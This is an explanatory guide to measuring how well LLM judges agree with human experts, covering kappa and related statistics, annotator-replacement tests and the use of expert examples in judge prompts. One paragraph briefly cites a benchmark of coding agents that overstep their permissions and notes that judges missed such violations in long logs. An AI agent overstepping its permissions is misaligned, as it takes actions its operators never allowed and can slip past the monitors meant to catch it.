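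Reporting more coefficients doesn't help much. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers and found that many report several statistics side by side as if each were separate evidence. On pass-or-fail labels, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number. The rank correlations match the others because ranking only two labels doesn't change the correlation. Kappa can differ from these five, and the gap reflects how far the judge's failure rate is from the expert's. For the first refund prompt, phi is 0.43 and kappa is 0.41, because the judge fails 12 answers and the expert fails 20. For the revised prompt, both are 0.75, because the judge and expert each fail 20.

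Another candidate is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends as the right metric for judges. The paper explains the choice through Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The first prompt has a balanced accuracy of 67.5 percent, the revised prompt 87.5 percent, and the judge that passes everything 50 percent. Neither balanced accuracy nor Youden's J depends on how many failures the sample contains, which is useful for a team that went looking for failures to label. Both still combine two kinds of error into one figure, so the team should report the four counts alongside it.

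### When failures are rare

The shop enriched its sample so that a fifth of the answers are failures. In the assistant's daily work the share might be one in twenty. If the revised judge kept its 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, its other statistics would still change:

| Share of answers that are failures | Raw agreement | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 80% | 0.75 |
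| 5% | 94% | 46% | 0.55 |
| 1% | 95% | 14% | 0.22 |

The judge makes no more mistakes per good or bad answer in the bottom row than in the top one. Good answers are so common, though, that 5 percent of them outnumber the failures, and chance agreement is already over 93 percent, which leaves kappa little room. The same false alarms would inflate a simple count of failures. (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct such counts.)

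A low kappa may come from the sample or from the judge, and you can't tell which from the kappa alone. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports that Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and values just below zero on two others. The paper's explanation is that violations were rare, so a few disagreements on them were enough to push agreement below chance. The arithmetic is right, but the judge may still be at fault. If 100 runs include two with violations, and a judge misses both and flags two other runs instead, raw agreement is 96 percent and kappa is −0.02. Kappa is the fairer description, because the judge found neither violation. When the researchers read the judges' reasoning, they found that most disagreements came from runs with very long logs. They suspect the judges lost track of how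 much the agent had used, which would be a real weakness in the judges.

Some researchers avoid kappa on skewed data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are skewed by design, and reports raw agreement along with two alternatives to kappa. Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes chance agreement of one half, so it equals $2p_o - 1$ for two labels. Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average of the two raters' failure rates. Both are designed to stay high when raw agreement is high, so they can overrate a judge that misses rare failures. On the refund development set, the judge that passes everything gets a PABAK of 0.60 and an AC1 of 0.76, barely below the first prompt's AC1 of 0.78. A team whose judge exists to catch rare failures is better off reporting sensitivity and precision and collecting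 more examples of failures.

### Several criteria, ties and "can't tell"

Judges often grade several criteria, and an overall kappa can hide poor agreement on one of them. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, one criterion applies to 80 percent of items and has a kappa of 0.9, while another applies to 5 percent and has a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa near 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know how the team combined the criteria to interpret either one.

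*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) compared three judges with a consensus of human raters on replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The overall kappas were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappas on single criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. If the shop later adds a judgment on tone to the one on refund rules, it should measure agreement on each separately.

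When judges compare two answers, their agreement rate depends on how ties are handled. *MindTailor* (2026), on emotional-support chatbots, measured how often pairs of LLM judges gave the same verdict. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed on 66 percent of items when ties counted as a label, and on 82 percent when the researchers kept only items that neither judge had called a tie. Dropping ties removes many of the close calls, so the second figure measures agreement on an easier task.

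Judges that may decline to answer cause the same difficulty. Suppose the revised refund judge may answer "can't tell", and does so for the four failures it used to miss and for six good answers. If the team drops those ten, sensitivity is 100 percent. If it treats "can't tell" as a pass, sensitivity is still 80 percent. If it treats "can't tell" as a failure and sends those answers to a person, sensitivity is 100 percent, but false alarms rise from four to ten. Rao and Callison-Burch stress that these results are answers to different questions, and found that papers almost never present the choice of rule as deliberate. They recommend stating the rule along with coverage, the share of items the judge decided, which would be 90 percent here.

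### Graded scores

On a scale from 1 to 5, exact agreement is too harsh, since it counts a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa fixes this by charging more for larger gaps:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of answers that the expert grades $i$ and the judge grades $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. With squared weights, a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) scores answers in three ways. It uses kappa with squared weights for the score that has ordered levels and ordinary kappa for the other two.

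Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure, is $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, so it suits a team whose experts each graded only part of the sample. A team can choose how to measure the distance between labels, depending on whether they are unordered categories, ranks or numbers.

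Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how close their relation is to a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the order of the scores. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the expert's.

These can differ widely. Suppose the expert scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 for clarity, and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4.

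| Measure | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation | 1.00 | The judge is always a grade too strict |
| Exact agreement | 0% | Every miss is by a single grade |
| Mean absolute error | 1 grade | The judge ranks the answers perfectly, and its errors all go one way |
| Weighted kappa (squared) | 0.71 | Whether the judge is strict or erratic |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | 0.71 | The same |

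Which one matters depends on how the team uses the scores. If it only wants to know which of two versions of the assistant is clearer, a judge that is equally strict with both does no harm. But if it sends every answer below 3 back for rewriting, a strict judge will cause good answers to be sent back. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports several measures. Correlations show whether a judge can rank systems, mean absolute error shows how far the judge's scores are from the human scores, and kappa shows how well they agree on whether the work passes, which is the key decision in German grading.

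Mean absolute error also needs a baseline, because a judge that gives every answer a 4 will have a small error if nearly every answer deserves a 4. It helps to report the average *signed* difference too, which shows whether the judge scores too high or too low. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual translation benchmark, LLM judges scored 0.21 points below people on average on a five-point scale, with a mean absolute error of 0.69. The judges were slightly strict overall, but most of the error went in both directions, so adding 0.21 points to every score would remove little of it.

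### Expert–expert agreement as the yardstick

Ranges of kappa have conventional names, such as "moderate" for values around 0.5 and "substantial" for those around 0.7, but the names are the same however hard the task is. A better standard is how well two experts agree on the same items, because we can hardly expect a judge to agree with an expert more than another expert does.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) chose the judge for *PRBench*, a benchmark of professional questions in law and finance, by comparing three candidate judges with two experts. On 101 tasks, the experts and the candidates marked whether responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each rubric criterion. The researchers then averaged each candidate's agreement with the two experts.

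| Grader | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

A kappa of 0.60 is better than it may look, because the experts reached only 0.589 with each other. Two judges score higher than the experts on kappa, but the experts score higher on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The differences are small on both measures. Akyürek and colleagues picked o4-mini because it cost less.

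The comparison is fair because it pairs each judge with one expert at a time, just as it pairs the experts with each other. Many papers instead measure the judge against the average or majority of several people, then compare the result with the agreement between two individuals. This favours the judge, because a group's average contains less noise than one person's score. For example, M-GATE reports a correlation of 0.78 between the mean of three judges and the mean of three people, and calls it at least as high as the 0.71 between pairs of people. By the standard formula for averaged ratings (Spearman–Brown), two panels of three such people would correlate at about 0.88, which is higher than the judges' 0.78.

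*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* also checks its judges against a label aggregated from five experts, but adds the judges' kappas with each expert separately, which range from 0.66 to 0.88. Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91 across the three scores, so the judges agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In Yang, Ma and colleagues' *DeepSurvey* (2026), on a system that writes literature surveys, the judge's kappa with experts was 0.65, slightly below the 0.70 between experts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a judge's scores to correlate with the human consensus, then accepts the judge as human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801.

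A judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* computes weighted kappa for each pair of experts as well as for the judge, and argues that F1 against the experts' median label gives little insight on subjective tasks. An F1 of 0.6 might be poor, or it might be what a fourth expert would have scored.

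The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviews 134 studies, and in one of them the same judge agreed with at least one expert on 83 percent of items but with the majority of experts on only 51 percent. If agreeing with any one expert is enough, the judge can't be wrong on a pass-or-fail question that divides the experts, so more disagreement among them makes the judge look better. In the studies that reported them, raw agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83, and kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across 10. Because the reference can change the result so much, those ranges are of little use for predicting how well a new judge will agree with experts. Agreement also depends on the items, even when the reference is fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it validated ordinary medical concepts and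 0.24 when researchers had altered them.

#### Why experts disagree

If experts' disagreement limits what a judge can achieve, it helps to know what causes that disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's medical answer met a given criterion. Physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. Since they marked 77 percent of criteria as met, this works out to a kappa of a little under 0.4, well below PRBench's. OpenAI's grader for HealthBench, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

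Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Which physician did the grading explained 2.4 percent of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent was specific to the case and includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as differences of opinion. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers measured an answer's quality by the physicians' own votes.

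Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement among experts, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. Missing context accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation, so showing experts the full order and conversation should help a little but won't make them unanimous.

Some answers may have more than one defensible label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that many rating tasks make people pick just one, and researchers then merge the picks into a single "gold" label. A judge that picks another defensible label is marked wrong. The policy expert could flag such answers while labelling, and the team could report agreement with and without them.

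This also means that a judge can have the same kappa as the experts but make worse errors. Two experts with a kappa of 0.6 may disagree only on borderline answers, while a judge with the same kappa might pass a clearly wrong answer that both experts reject. The team should look separately at the items on which the experts agree, because the judge's disagreements there can't be explained by the answers being borderline.

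The refund shop has only one expert, so it can't measure agreement between experts. The closest substitute is the expert's agreement with themself on the 24 answers they relabelled a week later. If 22 labels stayed the same, that is 92 percent, and a judge with 92 percent raw agreement matches the expert's labels about as often as the expert does when relabelling.

### The alternative annotator test

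Comparing two kappas by eye leaves open whether the difference is luck. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three people who label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and asks whether the LLM represents the group as well as one of its members does. It goes like this:

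1. Hold out one person. For each item, compute the share of the remaining people whose label matches the LLM's, and the share whose label matches the held-out person's. (For numerical scores, the test uses the distance from the others' scores instead.)
2. Count how often the LLM's share is at least as high as the person's. This fraction of the items is $\rho^f$. Count how often the person's share is at least as high as the LLM's, which gives $\rho^h$. A tie counts for both.
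3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$ with a paired t-test. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects that people cost more than LLMs. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this for each person, and adjust the results for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins.
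5. If the LLM wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

Calderon and colleagues compare two LLMs that both pass by averaging each one's $\rho^f$ over all the people. This average is the probability that the LLM does at least as well as a randomly chosen person, which is easier to explain to a manager than kappa.

Suppose the shop had three refund experts, A, B and C, who labelled the same 100 answers, and the test holds out A. Whenever B and C disagree, the judge and A each match exactly one of them and tie. So everything depends on answers where B and C agree and only one of the judge and A joins them. Say that A does so on 12 answers and the judge on 7. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.93. The judge is behind by 0.05, and the test statistic is

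$$t = \frac{(\rho^h - \rho^f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.05 - 0.2}{0.435/\sqrt{100}} \approx -3.4$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. That is a clear win for the judge. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, $t$ is about −1.1 and the judge doesn't win. In other words, a judge can "win" against an expert while being somewhat worse, and the size of the allowance decides it.

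Rare failures are a problem here too. Suppose that A, B and C all fail the same nine answers out of a hundred, and A alone fails three more. A judge that passes every answer without reading it loses to A on the nine and wins on the three. It trails A by 0.06, so with an allowance of 0.2 it comfortably beats A. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, which a team with few failures should use. They also offer one for comparison with a single expert, which is closer to the shop's situation.

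They tried the standard test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed the test for colour features but struggled with the shape of the lesion.

### Testing without shared annotators

The test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens on teams with many part-time reviewers. Its three inventors and others have since published a successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a panel's labels stay as consistent when an LLM replaces one of its members. It needs at least three labels per item, but different people can label different items.

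The computer draws a random sample of the items with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. For each item it draws three human labels, then makes a second panel in which the LLM's label replaces one of the three. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels, $R_h$, and for the mixed panels, $R_m$, and then

$$(R_m - R_h) + 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

The last term, the allowance, lets disagreement rise by at most 10 percent, so it is very small when people agree strongly and larger when they don't. For panels of other sizes, the test scales the allowance down or up. The whole procedure is repeated 300 times, and the LLM passes if the total is above zero in about 95 percent of the repetitions.

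Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which makes it harder for a judge that passes every answer to qualify. If three experts fail a tenth of the answers and have an alpha of 0.8, replacing one of them with such a judge lowers alpha to about 0.37, far more than the allowed drop of 0.02.

Omar and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the right labels. AltRA-Test accepted 98 percent of the simulated LLMs that were more accurate than the simulated people when it had 200 items, and 88 percent when it had 100. In both cases it accepted under 5 percent of the less accurate ones. It also made better decisions than the earlier test where both applied. They also tested 18 models on 20 real datasets. LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.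 Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people had an alpha of 0.90 and the best mixed panel had 0.61.

One dataset, of small photographs, has known correct answers. On it, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

### What a passing result allows

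Passing either test supports only the use of this model with this prompt in place of one more labeller from the same pool, on items like those in the sample. That is what a research team about to hire a fourth annotator needs to know. Changing the prompt or the criterion requires a new test.

A pass doesn't show that the labels are right, since both tests compare the judge with people. If every refund clerk believes that the five-day limit covers the bank's delay, a judge with the same belief will pass. A pass is also meaningless if the people agree too little with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

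The tests also give everyone's labels equal weight, but a team that grounds a judge in one expert has usually decided that the expert's labels should count more. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool with a larger and a smaller group that held different views. An LLM that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. In the shop, the smaller group might be the one person who handles disputes, and a judge could then pass by grading like a typical clerk. When the groups are known, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each one, but that requires at least three labels per item from each group, and the shop has only one such expert.

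When a judge replaces only one of three human labellers, the other two can also outvote its mistakes. But the refund judge will work alone on thousands of answers, so its individual errors matter more, and the team needs to know which failures it misses. Even with the revised prompt, it misses four on the development set, and the team still has to check whether its 92 percent agreement with the expert holds on the hundred answers in the test set.

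## Putting expert examples in the judge's prompt

The first refund judge missed 12 of the 20 failures in the development set. Its prompt contained the refund policy but did not show how the policy expert applies it. The quickest fix is to copy some of the expert's graded answers into the prompt as few-shot examples.

### What an example contains

The judge prompt that Husain wrote for Honeycomb appears in full on hamel.dev. It describes the query language, gives some guidelines, and then shows three queries with critiques and verdicts from Phillip Carter, Honeycomb's expert. (A trace, in the table below, is the record of one request's path through a software system.)

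| The user's request | The AI's query | Carter's critique | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show traces from a certain IP address | Filters by the address and counts the results, grouped by trace | Does what the user asked, without needless complexity | Good |
| Show the slowest trace | Finds the longest duration, but doesn't group by trace | Returns the longest duration over time, not the trace it belongs to | Bad |
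| Count the values of a field per hour | Counts correctly, over a time range of 3,600 seconds | One hour of data can't show an hourly pattern, which takes at least 36,000 seconds | Bad |

Both bad queries look reasonable, so they show the limits of what Carter accepts better than a query with a syntax error would. Each critique also covers what the query gets right before the fault that decided the verdict. The ten-hour minimum in the last critique is Carter's own standard, which a model couldn't work out from a description of the query language.

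Most of the mistakes Husain has seen in judge prompts are in the examples. Some prompts have no critiques, or only terse ones. Others have examples that are too similar, or that leave out information the expert relied on, such as details about the customer.

The refund team can build its examples in the same way. Two answers from its pool of 40 make a useful pair because they differ in little except the point that matters:

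| Part of the example | Failing answer | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When will I get my money back for the kettle? | When will I get my money back for the lamp? |
| Order record | Returned on time, paid by card | Returned on time, paid by card |
| Assistant's answer | The money will be in your account within five business days. | We will issue your refund within five business days. Your bank may then take another week. |
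| Expert's reason | We have five business days to issue the refund, and the bank may take another week. The answer promises a date we don't control. The tone is fine and the customer qualifies. | Gives our deadline correctly and warns that the bank may take longer. It could be friendlier, but that isn't enough to fail it. |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass |

The passing answer keeps the judge from concluding that any mention of five business days is wrong.

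### Why the reason comes before the verdict

Honeycomb's prompt tells the model to write a detailed critique first and then give its verdict, in the format of the examples. It ends with the new request, the new query and a marker that opens a critique, so the natural continuation is a critique. (One small flaw is that the instruction asks for a "pass/fail" judgment, while the examples use "good" and "bad".)

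A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The verdict can therefore depend on the faults described in the critique only if the critique comes first. If the verdict comes first, the model is likely to write a critique that justifies it.

That argument is plausible, but Husain doesn't test it, and some evidence suggests the benefit is small. When Omar and colleagues asked their judges for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed AltRA-Test in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 37.3 percent for a plain prompt. Many current models also reason before they write any output, so the order of the output matters less. The team still needs the critique to find out why judge and expert disagree, and putting it first takes no extra work.

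### How much examples help

The published results are mixed. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, report one of the better ones. They built a judge for ChatInvent, an AstraZeneca assistant that designs molecules and plans how to make them. Five experts scored 30 of its answers for completeness, relevance, clarity and staying within scope, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each. The researchers drew examples from 20 of the answers and tested the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the other ten. Its mean alignment with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86. (Mean alignment is one minus the average gap between the two scores.)

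Ten answers with four scores each make 40 scores, so the gain totals two and a half points, or five half-point steps. Two or three answers could account for all of it. The paper also lists 20 examples for the improved judge, but the released version includes only eight.

A much larger experiment suggests that examples mainly change how strict a judge is. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether chatbots' answers were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, first from instructions alone and then with four examples added. The table shows how each judge's errors against the experts' labels changed. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, giving more weight to the more common one.

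| Judge | Violations missed | Acceptable answers flagged | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 112 → 129 | 252 → 215 | 0.890 → 0.898 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 198 → 206 | 195 → 145 | 0.883 → 0.895 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 229 → 258 | 153 → 135 | 0.885 → 0.881 |
| Fanar | 318 → 224 | 16 → 48 | 0.816 → 0.862 |

Fanar, a Qatari model, missed about three-quarters of the violations when its prompt had no examples and a little over half when it did. Its safety filter blocked some items, so its counts come from fewer answers. The other three models were fairly accurate without examples. Examples made them more lenient, so they flagged fewer acceptable answers but missed more violations.

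The first refund judge is more like Fanar, since it misses 60 percent of failures and rarely fails a good answer. If the pattern holds, examples should help it. For a judge that is already accurate, examples may only reduce one kind of error while increasing another.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with graded scores. Three open models scored health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Giving them examples made them use more of the scale, but did not make them much better at telling good advice from bad. The spread of their scores rose from 32 to 62 percent of the spread in people's scores, while their correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.12.

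Omar and colleagues also tested newer models, and on average examples made little difference. With five random examples in the prompt, judges passed AltRA-Test in 35.3 percent of cases, slightly less often than with the plain prompt. When examples were added, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 65 to 80 percent of datasets, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 41 to 29 percent.

Pass rates can hide large changes, though. On the loneliness dataset, examples improved all 11 judges, and the best agreement between people and a judge rose from 0.57 to 0.69. Every judge still failed because people agree so strongly with one another on that dataset. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between two answers, people agree much less, with an alpha of 0.28, and examples made eight of the 11 judges worse. Perhaps examples can convey a shared labelling rule but not tastes that vary from person to person.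 If so, they may work well for a refund policy.

The study closest to the shop's plan is also the least conclusive. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, used a legal expert's assessments and comments as examples. The expert had decided, among other things, whether each of 30 sets of passages from European Court of Human Rights cases was sufficient to conclude that a violation had occurred. Three LLM judges then made the same decision with and without the examples.

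With expert examples in the prompt, Gemma 2's kappa with the expert rose from −0.03 to 0.20, Llama 3.1's fell from 0.40 to 0.30, and Mixtral's barely changed. There were so few items that Llama's 95 percent interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71 without examples and from 0.00 to 0.60 with them. These results are compatible with examples helping, hurting or having no effect. The models are also old, so even a clear result might not apply to current ones.

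### How many examples to use

Omar and colleagues also varied the number of random examples from zero to 15 on five datasets. In most cases, results changed little after the first three to five examples, and only four pass-or-fail decisions changed after five. The exceptions were EPIC, a dataset on irony, where results depended more on the number of examples, and SOMOS, a dataset of ratings of synthetic speech, where two Gemini models kept improving up to 15. People hardly agree on the SOMOS ratings (alpha 0.05), so improvement there may not mean much.

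More examples can help when they are closely related to the item being judged. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) uses collections in which trained assessors graded how well passages answer a search query. In its method, ExecJudges, Claude Opus 5.5 writes short programs for each query, and these programs grade the passages. When the model first saw 16 graded passages for the same query, the programs' agreement with the assessors (alpha) rose by between 0.096 and 0.166 on three collections. More than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade, and increasing the number of labels from 12 to 16 added at most 0.024.

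Those are gains for programs, though, and a program that an LLM writes from examples isn't an LLM judge that has examples in its prompt. The researchers also gave the labels to ordinary LLM judges, whose alpha rose by 0.035 to 0.107 on the same collections. Here are the results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded passages in batches:

| Collection | No labels | 16 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
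| Web search 2019 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Web search 2020 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Web search 2021 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| News articles | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| COVID-19 research | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On the web searches, the judge kept improving well beyond five examples. Many of these figures come from single runs, where Agichtein and colleagues treat differences under 0.04 as ties. Most of the web-search gains are larger than that. On the other two collections, even 64 labels made no real difference.

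The two studies may be compatible. Five random examples from a whole dataset can show a judge the format and roughly how strict to be, and a sixth adds little. An example about the same search query can show which evidence the assessors accepted for that query. In the refund case, a third example about bank delays would probably add little, while the first one about gift cards could help a lot. The shop might start with six or eight examples covering its main issues, and add another when the development set reveals an issue they don't cover.

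### Which examples to choose

Agichtein and colleagues found that the choice of labels mattered more than their number. Adding the three labelled passages that best matched the query's keywords changed the programs' alpha by between −0.001 and 0.031. Four labelled passages, one for each grade, raised it by 0.054 to 0.104. The researchers suggest that the keyword matches helped less because they didn't cover all the grades. Picking one passage per grade requires knowing the grades in advance. That is a limitation in their setting, but the shop's expert has already labelled the pool.

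Examples near the boundary of a label are especially informative. One query in the study was for an example of what a family advocate does. Programs written without labels gave a passage about child advocates a 0 because they checked mainly for the words "family" or "parent". The labelled examples included passages about victim advocates and nurse advocates that were graded 2, and programs written from these examples also gave the child advocate passage a 2, which matched the assessors' grade.

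Raad and colleagues chose one clear and one borderline case for each verdict. That seems sensible, provided the expert is sure about the borderline cases. In the drug-discovery study, one expert marked only 1 of 30 answers as falling short of the assistant's scope, while another marked 13. A majority vote still gives each of those answers a label, but using a disputed answer as an example would teach the judge a distinction that the experts don't agree on. If the refund expert relabels an answer a week later and changes the verdict, that answer should stay out of the prompt until the expert has settled the rule.

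#### Passes and failures

The mix of verdicts in the examples may influence a judge independently of their content. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested this on answers to questions about videos. Each prompt had four examples, of which one, two or three had a "yes" verdict and the rest had a "no". According to the subtitle, the bias is "directional, not symmetric", so a majority of "yes" verdicts and an equal majority of "no" verdicts don't have equal and opposite effects.

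The design can't fully isolate the effect of the mix. Each uneven mix used only one set of four examples, so its effect could come from those particular examples. The examples also went to the model that wrote the answers, so they may have changed the answers as well as the grading.

An even split, as Raad and colleagues used, is a reasonable default, but it overstates how common failures are, since only about one in 20 of the refund assistant's everyday answers is bad. In the news collection, a similar mismatch led some of the classifiers that Agichtein and colleagues trained for comparison to mark far too many documents as relevant. For a typical query, 9 of the 16 labels marked a relevant document, but only 3.5 percent of the documents to be graded were relevant.

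An LLM judge could make the same mistake. The ExecJudges prompts state how common each grade is, and the refund prompt could say that most answers pass. But this might make the judge more reluctant to fail answers, which is already its main weakness, so the team should track sensitivity as well as false alarms.

#### Order

The order of the examples can matter too. Raad and colleagues alternated the verdicts to limit any effect of position, and *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* kept the order constant to keep it from distorting the comparison. Neither measured how much order changes a judge's verdicts. The refund team can measure this by running the development set with the same examples in three orders. If five verdicts change when only the order does, an improvement of two or three answers after adding an example is weak evidence that the example helped.

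### Label alone or label with reason

Labeled examples can help even without reasons. The search judges received passages and grades with no explanations, and the examples in UDHRBench helped Fanar catch more violations although the judges gave only a label and a rating.

When an example gives only the expert's label, the judge has to infer the reason for it, which is hardest when the expert accepted an answer despite a fault. In the drug-discovery study, the judge marked some answers down because a table lacked a column, and in two of those cases an expert had noted the same omission but still rated the answer complete. Adding a sentence to such an example saying that the column doesn't matter to the user would give the judge the reason for the rating.

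Some indirect evidence suggests that examples without reasoning can do harm. *MedUPS* (2026), a study of models that diagnose uncommon medical cases, found that performance declined when the prompt included five solved cases with only their answers. The paper suggests that such examples probably encourage short outputs with too little reasoning, and the effect was largest for the models that normally reason most. Although diagnosis differs from grading, a judge whose examples contain only verdicts might also reason too little.

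The expert's reasons probably don't need polishing, though incomplete comments are worth rewriting. Namazov and colleagues tried the legal expert's comments in their original, brief form and in a more formal version. The formal version gave a lower kappa in five of six comparisons, but the differences were well within the margin of error.

The shop's team can easily test this by running the judge on the development set with and without the examples' reasons, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the failures caught and the false alarms.

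### Fixed or retrieved examples

Honeycomb's prompt uses the same three examples for every query. On hamel.dev, Husain mentions an "advanced approach" of choosing examples for each item. Typically, software converts every example in the pool into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. When a new answer arrives, the software finds the examples with the closest embeddings and inserts them in the prompt. For a question about a gift card, the prompt would then include earlier answers about gift cards. LangSmith and MemAlign both store expert feedback for use in later prompts, so the pool can grow as people correct the judge.

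Retrieval is attractive when the pool is too large for one prompt and covers many different issues. But it also makes the judge harder to control:

- The nearest examples may all be passes, so the mix of verdicts changes from one item to the next.
- A wrong label affects only the items close to it, where it can easily go unnoticed.
- Similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar issue. An answer that wrongly promises money "in your account" could bring up three good answers about refund dates and none about the bank's delay.

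Husain gives no measurements of how well retrieval works in a judge. When Yoshida and colleagues had a model predict experts' comments, retrieving similar past comments helped less than even the first draft of a written rubric.

With a pool of only 40 examples, the shop has little reason to do this. At 250 words each, all 40 would total about 10,000 words, which current models can easily handle. Fixed examples also suit prompt caching, in which a provider stores the processed start of a prompt and charges less to reuse it. The team can choose eight examples that cover the main issues, read the whole prompt, and know that the judge sees the same examples for every answer.

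### Keeping examples out of the score

An answer used as an example in the prompt can't also be used to test the judge, because the prompt already contains the expert's verdict on it. Testing the judge on such answers is called leakage, and it can make a useless change look like a large improvement.

Suppose the refund team had no separate pool and took five of the 12 missed failures from the development set as examples. The judge could get those five right by copying the verdicts from its prompt. Its sensitivity would rise from 40 percent (8 of 20) to 65 percent (13 of 20), even if it graded every other answer as before.

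Removing the five examples from the development set doesn't fully solve this. The judge would then catch 8 of the remaining 15 failures, so its rate would rise from 40 to 53 percent only because the team had removed five answers that it got wrong. For a fair comparison, the team would need to run the old prompt on the same reduced set. Raad and colleagues removed their four examples from a set of more than 3,000 answers, where the effect is negligible, but it matters in a set with only 20 failures.

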